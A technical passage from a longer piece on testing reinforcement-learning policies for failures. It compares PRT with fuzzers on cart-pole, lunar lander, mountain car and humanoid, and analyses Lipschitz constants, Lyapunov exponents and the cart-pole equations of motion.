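The study adds two other problems. In mountain car, an underpowered car in a valley must rock back and forth to reach a flag on the right-hand hill within 200 steps. Its starting position ranges from −1 to 0 and its starting velocity from −0.05 to 0.05. The hardest start is standing still at the bottom, so PRT favours the centre of these ranges. In humanoid, a two-legged robot with 17 controlled joints must walk for 1,000 steps without falling. Each test case shifts 47 positions and velocities of the robot's standing pose by up to 0.01, and PRT again favours the edges.

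Lin and colleagues trained the policies with standard algorithms (PPO for cart-pole and lunar lander, TQC for mountain car, DSAC-T for humanoid). They repeated the training until 100,000 random tests found at least one failure but fewer than 500. They checked that the hardest starts were solvable, so that they could attribute every failure to the policy. They compared their method with MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, random testing, a quality-diversity search for failures that differ in behaviour, and G-Model, which generates starts with a diffusion model. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

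| | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| **Tests to first failure** | | | | |
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

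PRT needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. The fuzzers did worse than random testing on cart-pole, where the return doesn't help guide their search. On lunar lander, some passing starts in the middle of the range have low returns, which can lead a fuzzer away from the failures near one corner.

Mountain car suits MDPFuzz because low-return passing starts surround the failures, so the return falls as starts get closer to them. However, MDPFuzz's average of 96 excludes the 2,000 passing runs that Lin and colleagues used as seeds. At a failure rate of 56 in 100,000, 2,000 random starts would include about one failure.

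Some of the comparisons are less certain. On humanoid, PRT did not differ statistically significantly from either CureFuzz or the quality-diversity search, and MDPFuzz ran without its coverage guidance, which would have taken about nine minutes per test. CureFuzz's published code did not match its published formulas, and Lin and colleagues followed the code. They set the quality-diversity search's parameters for three problems by analogy with another problem.

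### Clustering or hard starts?

PRT relies on knowing that failures cluster and where they are likely to be. *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) studies how much a tester can gain from assumptions about the shape, size and orientation of failure regions. A simple calculation gives a limit on that gain when the tester knows nothing about where the regions are.

If failing starts fill a fraction θ of the range and are equally likely to lie anywhere in it, each test has a chance θ of hitting a failure, wherever the tester puts it. Random testing needs 1/θ tests on average to find one. However well the tester spreads the tests, the chance of having found a failure after n tests is at most nθ, so the average is at least about 1/(2θ). Using clustering alone can therefore save at most about half of the tests that random testing needs.

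For cart-pole, θ is 226 in 100,000, so the lower limit is about 221 tests, and PRT took 63. PRT was also below the limit for lunar lander (70 tests against about 305) and mountain car (444 against about 893). In all three, much of the gain must have come from starting in the right place. For humanoid, PRT took 525 tests, which is above the limit of 446, so spreading the tests out could account for the gain.

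The experiments don't include a version of PRT without the priority for hard starts, so it's unclear how much clustering contributed. Mountain car comes closest to such a test, because its failures lay near position −0.3, not near −0.5 as Lin and colleagues had expected. But −0.3 is still nearer the centre than the edge, so the priority may have helped there too.

### Whether staying close helps

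Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with its coverage guidance than without it. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) reports serious bugs in the original code. On one test problem, for example, the program computed the shifted starts for the sensitivity score but never ran them. After corrections, MDPFuzz found more failures without guidance than with it on three of the four original problems.

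They then rewrote both versions from the published description and gave each 5,000 tests on seven problems. The simpler version found at least as many failures on all seven, including 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33% more in the driving simulator CARLA. They also tried 20 combinations of the guidance's main settings, and none justified using it. But both versions picked seeds by sensitivity, so the study doesn't show whether the sensitivity score helps.

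Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven problems, including cart-pole, where Lin and colleagues found fuzzers much slower. The two studies used different policies and measures. Mazouni and Gotlieb counted every failure, so a fuzzer could raise its score by searching near failures it had already found.

The exception was lunar lander, where the fuzzers only tied with random testing. To find out why, Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy from 4 million evenly spaced starts, with each component of the push between −1000 and 1000. About 0.5% failed, and the failures were visibly denser in one corner. They had expected the fuzzers to move towards that corner, and concluded that searching by small changes is limited. Failures can cluster when viewed across the whole range without there being a gradual path for a fuzzer to follow towards them.

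Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran five methods and random testing for 12 hours each on mountain car, bipedal walker and CARLA. A version of MDPFuzz updated after the replication found the most crashes on all three, with 11,945 on the walker against 8,026 for random testing. These totals depend heavily on how many tests a method can run in 12 hours, so the share of tests that crash is better evidence about clustering. If a slightly changed seed were no more likely to fail than a random start, that share would be about the same as under random testing.

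| Share of tests that crashed | Mountain car | Bipedal walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.91% | 1.81% | 6.61% |
| MDPFuzz | 1.31% | 3.32% | 15.19% |
| Quality-diversity | 1.20% | 5.56% | 9.02% |
| CureFuzz | 1.21% | 1.14% | 6.33% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1.21% | 1.32% | 3.81% |
| G-Model | 0.49% | 1.04% | 7.92% |

SeqDivFuzz, the one method not in the earlier comparison, stops runs early if they resemble previous ones. MDPFuzz's share is 1.4 to 2.3 times that of random testing, which suggests that neighbouring starts behave somewhat alike. The CARLA figures for MDPFuzz and the quality-diversity search varied a lot between repetitions. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the start or the path differs, which means many of the crashes may be near copies.

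The walker results provide little evidence about continuity in particular. Kang and colleagues follow the settings of He and colleagues, who change the sequence of ground types that the robot meets, although Kang and colleagues describe the same input as a continuous list of 15 numbers. With a finite number of possible sequences, any two different sequences are at least some minimum distance apart, and their margins differ by at most some maximum amount. Any map from sequences to margins then has a finite Lipschitz constant, however erratic it is.

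Different methods hardly ever found crashes from the same starts. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the methods explore different regions, and recommend combining them. But two methods can also find crashes from different starts within the same failure region. When Kang and colleagues grouped the failing starts by similarity, most methods' failures on mountain car and the walker fell into about two groups, the fewest their grouping score allows. This result fits methods finding failures in the same regions at least as well as it fits them exploring separate ones.

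Grouping the walker's falls by the robot's movements, rather than by their starts, gave about 16 groups under random testing. Similar starts can apparently lead to quite different falls, although two groups of starts is a coarse division.

### Block-shaped and point-shaped failures

Lin and colleagues also mapped where failures occur. They trained three policies each for cart-pole, lunar lander and mountain car, using eight algorithms in all, and ran up to 100,000 PRT tests per problem. In each problem, they found block-shaped failures around the hardest starts, whichever algorithm had trained the policy. They also found point-shaped failures scattered elsewhere. They left out humanoid because testing even two values for each of its 47 numbers would require about 140 trillion combinations.

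The paper does not assume Lipschitz continuity or any other kind. PRT treats the failure region as a cube whose side depends only on the number of tests and dimensions. In four dimensions, the side is about a third of the range after 99 tests and shrinks as the tester adds more. The cube sets the spacing between tests and contains no information about the simulator.

Failures can form a block even when the margin doesn't change continuously with the start. Suppose the margin is 1 for every start below 0.5 and −1 for every start from 0.5 upwards. The failing starts form a solid block, but the margin jumps at 0.5, so no finite Lipschitz constant K exists. Adaptive random testing would still work well here.

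Scattered failures don't show that there is a jump. 100,000 tests spread evenly over cart-pole's four dimensions give about 18 per dimension, or one every 0.06 of the range. Suppose K is 10 and the margin dips to −0.05 at one start, rising as steeply as K allows on every side. The failing region is then only 0.01 across, so at most one test on the grid can land in it, and the failure looks isolated. A larger K makes the region even narrower. The cart-pole plots also show only two of the four starting values at a time, so failures that look close together may be far apart in the other two.

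Lunar lander and mountain car have two dimensions, where the same number of tests gives a spacing of about 0.003. If a start fails by m and another 0.003 away passes, K must be greater than 300 times m. Lin and colleagues recorded verdicts and returns but not margins, so m is unknown and the isolated failures could be very slight. Measuring m would give a lower bound on K but could not rule out a jump, because a very large but finite K could produce the same difference in margins between a passing and a failing start, however close together they are.

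## From one step to a whole episode

The covering argument needs the run constant K, but a simulator's equations or code give at best a constant for one step. The two are connected by what Asadi and colleagues call the composition lemma, which says that when one function's output becomes another's input, their Lipschitz constants multiply. If one function at most doubles a gap and the next at most triples it, together they multiply it by at most six.

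### Multiplying the steps

One step of the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant of at most C = L + P·M, where L and M are the transition function's constants for the state and the action, and P is the policy's constant. An episode repeats this step T times, so the gap between two runs grows by a factor of at most C^T.

| Closed-loop constant C | Factor after 100 steps | Factor after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
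| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.0066 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 145 |
| 1.1 | 13,781 | 5 × 10²⁰ |

To bound K, suppose the margin at any step changes by at most c times the change in the state. The run's margin is the lowest margin at any step, so it changes by at most c times the largest gap between states at any step. K is therefore at most c if C is 1 or less, and at most c·C^T otherwise.

If c = 1 and a 500-step run passes with a margin of 0.05, every start within some radius of that run's start also passes. The radius is 0.05 if C is 0.99, about 0.0003 if C is 1.01, and 10⁻²² if C is 1.1. Double-precision numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so with C at 1.1 the result covers almost no start other than the one tested.

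When the policy is a neural network, the composition lemma also gives an upper bound on P, which is the product of the constants of all the layers. A ReLU layer has constant 1. In the maximum norm, a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix has a constant equal to the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The resulting bound is often loose, but *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

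The same powers determine how a simulator's own errors build up. Asadi and colleagues consider a model whose next state is wrong by at most Δ at every step. Under a fixed sequence of actions, its prediction after T steps is wrong by at most Δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)), where L is the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's. Over 500 steps, this bound is about 99Δ for L = 0.99 and 14,400Δ for L = 1.01. They give a linear example in which the error equals the bound.

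### Why the power overstates the growth

The gap grows by a factor of C^T only if every step stretches it as much as the worst step anywhere could. Even for the coasting trolley, with its constant of 1.1, the gap grows much more slowly. A trolley that starts δ ahead of another and δ faster is δ + 0.1tδ ahead after t steps. The gap has grown by a factor of 11 after 100 steps and 51 after 500, compared with 13,781 and 5 × 10²⁰ in the table.

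The difference between the bound and the real gap is larger when the policy stabilises the system. Suppose the next state is 1.1s + a. Without any action, every gap grows by 10% per step. If the policy chooses a = −0.3s, the next state is 0.8s and gaps shrink by 20% per step. But L is 1.1, M is 1 and P is 0.3, so C is 1.4. After 100 steps, the bound allows a gap 4 × 10¹⁴ times the original, while the real gap has shrunk to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times its original size. The formula uses only the size of the policy's response, so a response that shrinks the gap adds as much to C as an equally large one that widens it.

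A tester who can analyse the simulator and policy together should therefore work out the Lipschitz constant of the combined step, which is 0.8 in this example. This is harder when the policy is a large network. The constant also still describes the worst state, which a given run may never visit.

A limit on step length can also slow the growth of a bound. In *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, Adamczyk (2025) splits a step into the same state and action parts to bound how far a run strays from the straight line the agent would follow if it kept repeating its first action. If L is 1 and no step is longer than δ, the deviation after t steps is at most ½δMPt². This bound grows quadratically rather than exponentially with time because the limit on step length stops the policy's contribution from compounding. If L is above 1, the bound becomes exponential again.

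### Bounds for individual runs

Researchers who verify systems by simulation have replaced the single worst-case constant with bounds that follow each run. *Systematic Simulation Using Sensitivity Analysis* (Donzé and Maler, 2007) surrounds each simulated run with a tube meant to contain every run that starts within ε of that run's starting state. If the tested starts cover the permitted region and no tube touches a dangerous state, the system is safe. If a tube touches a dangerous state but the run at its centre does not, the method adds starts only in that neighbourhood. The method returns "safe", "unsafe" or, once the tubes are thinner than a chosen tolerance, "uncertain".

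The width of the tube comes from a sensitivity matrix, whose entries are the rates at which each number in the current state changes with each number in the starting state. The matrix starts as the identity, and a numerical solver updates it alongside the run. In a simulator with discrete steps, each update multiplies the matrix by the derivatives of the closed-loop step at the current state. The tube's radius is then roughly the norm of the matrix times ε. Because derivatives keep their signs, a stabilising policy makes the tube narrower.

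For systems with linear equations, this radius is exact. The trolley's matrix gives the true growth factor, 1 + 0.1t. Donzé and Maler tried the method on a linear system with 50 variables, two of which had uncertain starting values. A single run proved the system safe when the boundary of the dangerous region was at 2.6. With the boundary at 2.5, the answer was still uncertain after 25 runs, and with a finer tolerance the method found a real failure after 63.

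For nonlinear systems, the error in the radius is at most some constant multiple of ε², so halving ε cuts this bound to a quarter. But the multiple is unknown, and Donzé and Maler acknowledge that without it they have no formal proof.

*Verification of Annotated Models from Executions* (Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan, 2013) closes this gap by requiring the user to supply a discrepancy function, a proven upper bound on how far apart two runs can be, given their starting states and the time elapsed. The bound must shrink to zero as the starting states approach each other. One such function is the distance between the starting states multiplied by e^(Lt), where t is the elapsed time and L is here the Lipschitz constant of the system's rate of change. Several kinds of function that control engineers already use to prove that runs converge also qualify.

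Their example is an electrical circuit whose oscillations die away. Its Lipschitz constant is 2.9208, so the simple bound increases as e^(2.9208t) and allows the gap to grow about 2.2 million-fold in five units of time. Solving the equations shows that the gap actually shrinks to less than 2% of its original size. A discrepancy function based on a contraction metric, which measures distance with a suitably weighted combination of the variables, captures this convergence and so gives a useful bound.

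Given a valid discrepancy function, Duggirala and colleagues' method is correct whenever it answers "safe" or "unsafe". It is also guaranteed to finish if the system is safe or unsafe by some margin. However, it assumes that the governing equations change only on a schedule, with limits on when each change can occur. In a physics simulator, the state often triggers the change, as when a foot reaches the ground. A trained neural network also doesn't come with a discrepancy function.

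*DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) addresses this last difficulty by using a probabilistic algorithm to learn the sensitivity of runs from a black-box simulator. It then uses the learned sensitivity to bound the states the system can reach in a limited time, so the bound may be wrong if the sensitivity is wrong. The user doesn't need to know the simulator's equations, but must supply a graph of the possible switches between modes of behaviour.

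Donzé and Maler also consider systems whose equations switch when the state reaches a certain surface. Two neighbouring runs reach the surface at slightly different times, and between those times they follow different equations. The sensitivity therefore jumps at the switch, and Donzé and Maler give a formula for the jump. The sensitivity stays finite as long as the run crosses the surface at an angle. If the run only grazes the surface, its neighbour may miss it, and the formula no longer applies.

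### When the policy causes the jump

These methods assume that nearby states lead to nearby states under the policy, which fails wherever a policy switches between discrete actions.

Suppose a state s on a line moves by 0.1 per step, and the policy pushes left when s is positive and right otherwise. The state goes from 0.001 to −0.099, and from −0.001 to 0.099, so a gap of 0.002 grows to 0.198. As the two starting states get closer together on opposite sides of zero, the gap after one step approaches 0.2 instead of zero. The transition function has L = 1, but the policy has no finite P, so C doesn't exist.

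This kind of jump depends on the simulator's time steps. If the policy could react continuously, two neighbouring runs crossing the boundary at an angle would switch actions at almost the same time and stay close, as in Donzé and Maler's analysis. In a simulator, one run may land just short of the boundary while the other crosses it, and then keep the old action for one more full step. Shorter steps make the jump smaller but don't remove it.

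A bound with an extra term is still available. If two actions taken from the same state lead to next states at most J apart, then a gap d grows to at most L·d + J in one step. After T steps it is at most

L^T·d + J(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)).

The second term doesn't depend on d, so spacing the tests more closely can't reduce it. With L = 1.01 and 500 steps, it is about 14,400 times J.

The Lipschitz constant also holds within groups of starts that lead to exactly the same sequence of actions. Only the transition function can widen the gap between two such runs, so the gap grows by a factor of at most L^T and P is irrelevant. But 500 choices between two actions allow about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ sequences. A sensible policy produces far fewer, but the tester doesn't know where one group ends and the next begins, since two tested starts may produce the same sequence while a start between them produces another.

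A jump in the state can leave the margin unchanged. In the example above, the two runs return to 0.001 and −0.001 at the second step and then repeat. Neither gets further than 0.099 from zero, so if failure means moving 1 unit from zero, both have a margin of 0.901. The risk of a jump in the margin is greatest where the policy's choice decides the outcome, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

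Policies with continuous actions can also come close to jumping. Barbara and colleagues trained networks to swing a pendulum upright with a torque between −1 and 1 newton metre. Without a limit on P, the trained policy had sharp boundaries across which the torque changed sign. They also trained networks built so that P could not exceed a chosen limit. With a limit of 4, the boundaries became visibly smoother and the score fell only slightly, from −153 to −157. Only the restricted policy could hold the pendulum up despite a delay of a tenth of a second.

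A limit of 3 hurt performance, which is unsurprising because the best policy for this task is known not to be smooth. Performance also depended on how the network was built to enforce the limit. On the video game Pong, two of the four methods never produced a winning policy when the limit was 20 or lower. A tester can therefore ask for a policy with a known P, but the developer may have to give up some performance to provide it.

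### Lyapunov exponents and chaotic policies

C^T is an upper bound that real runs may never approach. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, describes the growth that actually occurs along a run. For two runs that start extremely close together, it is the long-run average of the logarithm of the factor by which the gap between them grows at each step. The gap grows roughly as e^(λt). If λ is negative, the runs converge. If λ is positive but the runs stay within a bounded region, the system is chaotic, and tiny initial differences eventually produce quite different paths.

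In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured this exponent for trained policies on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of deterministic physics simulations. The tasks include moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart or swinging it up, and controlling two-legged walkers and a running "cheetah". These simulators differ from Gymnasium's, and the policies choose from a continuous range of actions.

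For each task, they trained three policies with each of three algorithms. SAC and TD3 learn directly from recorded experience, while Dreamer V3 first learns a model of the simulator. They then shifted the starting state by 0.0001 and followed the resulting differences for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every 10 steps to keep them small. They averaged the results over 20 starts.

With no actions, λ was zero on every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative on the point-mass and cart-pole tasks, so neighbouring runs converged under these policies. Both algorithms produced chaotic behaviour on the walker and cheetah tasks, and Dreamer V3 did so on all seven tasks. The last column of the table gives e^(100λ), the factor by which an extremely small gap would grow over 100 steps.

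| Task, under Dreamer V3 | λ per step | Growth over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | 26 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.0249 | 12 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 0.0149 | 4.4 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 21 million |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 10 million |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 690,000 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 29 |

At the walking task's rate, a gap doubles about every 4.3 steps. If K grew at the same rate, a tester varying two starting quantities would need four times as many runs for every 4.3 steps added to the episode. With four starting quantities, the factor would be 16. In one of Young and Pugeault's examples, changing the walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees under a SAC policy led to clearly different runs after 50 steps.

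The state can be chaotic while the reward remains steady. Under Dreamer V3, for example, the balancing cart-pole keeps moving but stays in a region where the reward is high. Young and Pugeault also computed a Lyapunov exponent for the sequence of rewards, and it was negative on the point-mass and cart-pole tasks for all three algorithms. It was positive on the walkers and the cheetah, where a policy that did well on average could still score badly after a tiny change to the starting state.

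A policy may be safe even if its margin is chaotic. If the margin fluctuates rapidly between 0.4 and 0.5 as the start changes, K is enormous but no run is near failure. K measures the steepness of the fluctuations but not their size, so the covering argument can't use the fact that they are small.

A negative exponent also does not prove that K is small. The exponent is a long-run average, so the gap between neighbouring runs may grow a lot before it shrinks, and a run can fail in the meantime. Averaging over 20 starts can also hide a few starts from which neighbouring runs separate.

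Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by adding a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. At each update, the learned model predicts three possible futures, and the spread between them is penalised. The exponent fell from 0.1688 to 0.0654 for standing and from 0.1614 to 0.1405 for walking, but rose from 0.0149 to 0.0235 for cart-pole swing-up. It became negative only for the point mass. When they added noise to the observations, the policies trained with the penalty scored better than the originals on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two.

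### Discounted scores

Discounting can offset the growth of the gap between two runs. Suppose the runs start a distance d apart and the reward has Lipschitz constants R in the state and R′ in the action. At step t the rewards differ by at most (R + P·R′)·C^t·d, and discounting multiplies this bound by γ^t. The discounted bounds form a geometric series with ratio γC. If γC is below 1, they sum to d times (R + P·R′)/(1 − γC), the value-function constant from Dann and colleagues' theorem.

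With γ = 0.99 and R + P·R′ = 1, the constant is about 50 for C = 0.99 and 10,000 for C = 1.01. For C = 1.1, the series has no finite sum. An episode of fixed length gives a finite constant because the series has finitely many terms. Over 500 steps, the constant is about 490 for C = 1.01 but about 4 × 10¹⁹ for C = 1.1.

This result requires a Lipschitz policy, so it doesn't cover one that switches between discrete actions. Asadi and colleagues prove a bound of R/(1 − γL) for the value of acting optimally with discrete actions, provided that γL is below 1. The bound doesn't include P because an optimal policy switches where both actions are equally good, so the value doesn't jump there even though the next state does. A learned policy generally switches in a slightly different place, where one action is better than the other, so its value can jump.

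Lyapunov exponents give a less pessimistic condition. Under a 2023 theorem by Wang, Herbert and Gao, which Young and Pugeault cite, a policy's expected score is Lipschitz in the policy's parameters if rewards and transitions are Lipschitz and λ is below −ln γ (equivalently, γe^λ < 1). The average growth factor e^λ replaces the worst-case constant C. The same reasoning applies to starting states if gaps grow no faster than a fixed multiple of e^(λt) from every start. The coasting trolley fails Dann and colleagues' condition but meets this one, because its gaps grow more slowly than any exponential.

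For γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01, and all seven Dreamer V3 exponents in the table exceed it. Above the threshold, the theorem gives only a weaker guarantee that the difference in score is at most a constant times the distance between the two policies' parameters raised to the power −ln γ/λ. This power is about 0.06 for the walking task, so the parameters would have to be roughly 70,000 times closer together to halve the bound.

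Discounting has limited use in testing. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 400 has less than 2% of the weight of one at the first step, so a policy's value can change smoothly even if a small shift in the initial state makes the robot fall at step 400. The tester still has to count that fall as a failure.

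## Cart-pole: working out the constant from the equations

Cart-pole is the easiest of the three simulators to analyse. Nothing collides and a few lines of arithmetic produce each new state, so a tester can work out the one-step constant L by hand.

### The equations

Let x and v be the cart's position and velocity, θ the pole's angle from upright in radians, ω its angular velocity, and F the push in newtons. The two actions set F to 10 or −10, as in the code of MTEnv, another library with a cart-pole simulator.

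Gymnasium's code uses a gravity of 9.8 m/s², a cart of 1 kg, and a pole of 0.1 kg with a half-length of 0.5 m. jeremybk21 (2023) published a copy of the file that keeps the same equations but lets the push take any value. With the numbers filled in, the code first computes

h = (F + 0.05·ω²·sin θ) / 1.1,

and from it the pole's angular acceleration α and the cart's acceleration β:

α = (9.8·sin θ − h·cos θ) / (0.5·(4/3 − cos²θ/11)),

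β = h − α·cos θ/22.

The 1.1 is the total mass, and 0.05 is the pole's mass times its half-length. The term 0.05·ω²·sin θ is the sideways pull of the swinging pole on the cart. In the formula for α, gravity tips a leaning pole further over, while accelerating the cart to the right tips the pole to the left. The denominator describes how strongly the pole resists turning. The 4/3 in it comes from treating the pole as a uniform rod turning about one end, and the subtracted term appears because the cart can roll. The last term of β is the pole's reaction on the cart.

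One step then covers 0.02 seconds:

x → x + 0.02v, v → v + 0.02β, θ → θ + 0.02ω, ω → ω + 0.02α.

Every right-hand side uses the old values, which is known as Euler's method. If the cart and pole are at rest with the pole upright, a push to the right gives the cart a velocity of 0.195 m/s and the pole an angular velocity of −0.293 rad/s. The position and the angle don't change until the following step.

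A tester should take the constants from the code under test, because published versions of the equations differ. Gymnasium's code links to a derivation by Florian (2007), who corrected errors in commonly used versions. Green's *Equations of Motion for the Cart and Pole Control Task* has 7/3 where Gymnasium has 4/3. With Gymnasium's other numbers, using 7/3 would reduce the effect that a small lean has on α from 15.8 to 8.7 per radian.

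### Where a finite constant exists

With either push held fixed, the next state is a smooth function of the current one. The equations use only sums, products, sines, cosines and a division, and only the division could cause a jump. Its denominator never reaches zero, because cos²θ lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the denominator between 0.62 and 0.67.

It still has no global Lipschitz constant, because of the ω² term. Near upright, α changes with the angle at a rate of 15.8 − 0.073ω² per radian. If two poles turn at 100 rad/s and their angles differ by a small amount δ, their angular velocities differ by about 14δ after one step. At 1,000 rad/s the difference is about 1,460δ, and it grows further with speed. Gymnasium sets no limit on angular velocity, so no finite L covers every state.

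On any closed, bounded region, the derivatives have a maximum and L is finite. Only ω needs a limit, because the cart's position and velocity don't appear in h, α or β, and the angle appears only inside sines and cosines. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) makes the corresponding assumptions in general form, confining states and controls to closed, bounded sets and requiring equations of motion with continuous second derivatives. Cart-pole, one of the paper's six test systems, has such equations if friction is absent or smooth.

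The pole's angular velocity ω is limited because the pole has little room to gain speed before an episode ends. Within 12° of upright, its angular acceleration is at most 17.5 rad/s². A pole that started almost at rest and accelerated at that rate across the whole 24° (0.419 radians) would reach √(2 × 17.5 × 0.419), or 3.8 rad/s. The simulator's 0.02-second time steps raise the limit slightly, to about 4.0 rad/s. The cart accelerates at no more than 9.9 m/s² over 4.8 metres, so its speed is limited to about 9.8 m/s. These limits hold for Gymnasium's default starts and for the wider range that Lin and colleagues use.

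### The one-step matrix

For an upright pole at rest, the derivatives of the step form a simple matrix. Each row shows how one number in the next state responds to small changes in the current state.

| | x | v | θ | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Next x** | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| **Next v** | 0 | 1 | −0.0143 | 0 |
| **Next θ** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| **Next ω** | 0 | 0 | 0.3155 | 1 |

The largest off-diagonal entry, 0.3155, is 0.02 seconds times 15.8, the change in angular acceleration per radian of lean. The matrix doesn't depend on the push, so it is the same for both actions.

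With metres, radians and seconds as units, this matrix multiplies the Euclidean distance between two states by at most 1.18. In the maximum norm, the factor is 1.32. Sensitivity is greater when the pole leans. At 12°, with a push towards the side of the lean, α changes by 18.7 per radian and the Euclidean factor rises to 1.21. This is the largest value in the reachable range, so it is the one-step constant L for a whole episode.

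Part of this factor reflects the choice of units, but the matrix's largest eigenvalue doesn't depend on them. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a gap along an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix leaves unchanged. Here the largest eigenvalue is 1 + √(0.02 × 0.3155), or 1.079. It applies when one pole leans δ further than the other and turns 3.97δ per second faster, with small offsets in the cart's position and velocity.

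| Factor used | One step | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, whole reachable range | 1.21 | 10⁴² |
| Euclidean, at upright | 1.18 | 5 × 10³⁵ |
| Largest eigenvalue, at upright | 1.079 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

Only the first row gives a valid bound for a whole run under a fixed sequence of pushes. The other two assume that the pole stays close to upright. Even the smallest figure is too large to be useful for covering the starting range. If a run stays 3° (0.052 radians) clear of the limit, dividing that margin by 4 × 10¹⁶ gives a radius of about 10⁻¹⁸ radians, which is less than the spacing between double-precision numbers near 0.05.

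The eigenvalue also shows that, at a discount factor of 0.99, cart-pole fails the condition that guarantees a Lipschitz value function, γL < 1. A gap along the eigenvector grows by a factor of 1.079 in every norm, so L is at least 1.079 whatever the units or norm, and γL is at least 1.069. The condition could hold only for discount factors below about 0.926, and at 0.926 a reward 50 steps ahead has about 2% of its full weight. As with the coasting trolley, the value function may still have a Lipschitz constant.

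### When the policy switches its push

All these constants apply to two states under the same push. If the states are on opposite sides of a boundary where the policy switches, the pushes differ by 20 newtons, so the cart's accelerations differ by 19.5 m/s² and the pole's by 29.3 rad/s². After one step, the cart's velocities differ by 0.39 m/s and the pole's angular velocities by 0.59 rad/s, however close the two states were.

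This jump of 34° per second is large compared with the differences between Lin and colleagues' test cases, whose starting angular velocities span only 4° per second in total. Adding a neutral action, as in the demonstration on Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?*, would only halve the jump wherever the policy moves from a push to no push.

Hardly any two passing cart-pole runs take the same pushes throughout, so a tester can rarely avoid the problem by comparing only runs that do. If two runs start with the same angular velocity but slightly different angles, receive identical pushes and both stay within 12°, the gap between their angles grows by a factor of at least 10¹³ over 500 steps. Both poles can therefore stay up only if their starting angles differ by less than 10⁻¹³ radians. If the angles differ by more than that, two passing runs must differ in at least one push, and they go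 through a jump each time their pushes differ.

The effect on the safety margin can still be small. Suppose one run pushes right and then left while its neighbour pushes left and then right. Near upright, the velocity differences cancel almost exactly after the second step, leaving a gap of 0.67° in the angle and 0.8 centimetres in the position, or about 6% and 0.3% of the permitted limits. If later pushes keep correcting the gap, the margin changes by only a few hundredths at the boundary. The equations can't show whether a given policy will keep correcting it, because that depends on all the policy's later choices.

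With a continuous push, as in jeremybk21's version, the switching jump disappears if the policy is also continuous. Wei and colleagues ensure this by building their controllers as networks with a preset Lipschitz constant. For example, a policy could push with 30 newtons per radian of lean plus 8 newtons per rad/s of angular velocity. Near upright, the gap between two poles under this policy shrinks in the long run by about 7% per step, although the carts may drift. The composition rule gives a closed-loop constant of 2.27 for the same policy, which does not reflect its stabilising effect.

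### The stopping rule

Gymnasium's code computes the next state before checking the 12° and 2.4-metre limits, so the stopping rule does not affect the smoothness of the transition function, though it does affect the recorded safety margin.

Suppose two poles are turning outwards at 1 rad/s. One reaches 12.001° and its run stops there. Its margin, as a fraction of the limit, is −0.0001. The other is at 11.999°, so it gets one more step and ends at 13.1°, with a margin of −0.095. The poles were only 0.002° apart, but their margins differ by about 0.095, and a gap would remain however close the two angles were on either side of the limit. With angular velocity limited to 4 rad/s, the last step can overshoot by up to 4.6°. The cart can overshoot by at most 20 centimetres.

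The simplest remedy is to give every failed run a margin of zero. This removes the jump without affecting any conclusion about passing runs, but it discards information about how badly a run failed. To keep that information, the tester has to continue the run past the limit. The copy by jeremybk21 allows this, because calling its step function after the end still applies the equations, with a reward of zero and a warning that the behaviour is undefined. The pole can then fall and swing freely, so the 4 rad/s bound no longer holds and the tester needs a larger L. Ordinary runs of that copy's single-cart version also need a larger L, because it raises the angle limit from 12° to 720°.

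The file also includes a version that simulates many carts at once, and this one does introduce a jump in the state. When a run ends, the code immediately replaces its state with a random starting state. If two poles are just on either side of the 12° limit, the one inside it stays near 12° and the one outside it is reset to almost upright. A tester using such a version has to save the final state before the reset.

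### The choice of integrator

The cart-pole code's integrator, which turns accelerations into a new state, can use Euler's method or a "semi-implicit" method that updates the velocities first and uses the new values to update position and angle. With the semi-implicit method, a switch of push also changes the angle within the same step, by 0.67°. The step is still smooth for a fixed push, and the largest eigenvalue rises from 1.079 to 1.083. Solving the linearised equations exactly also gives 1.083, so Euler's method slightly understates how quickly two poles separate. Over 500 steps, the exact factor is 1.8 × 10¹⁷, compared with 4 × 10¹⁶ for Euler's method.

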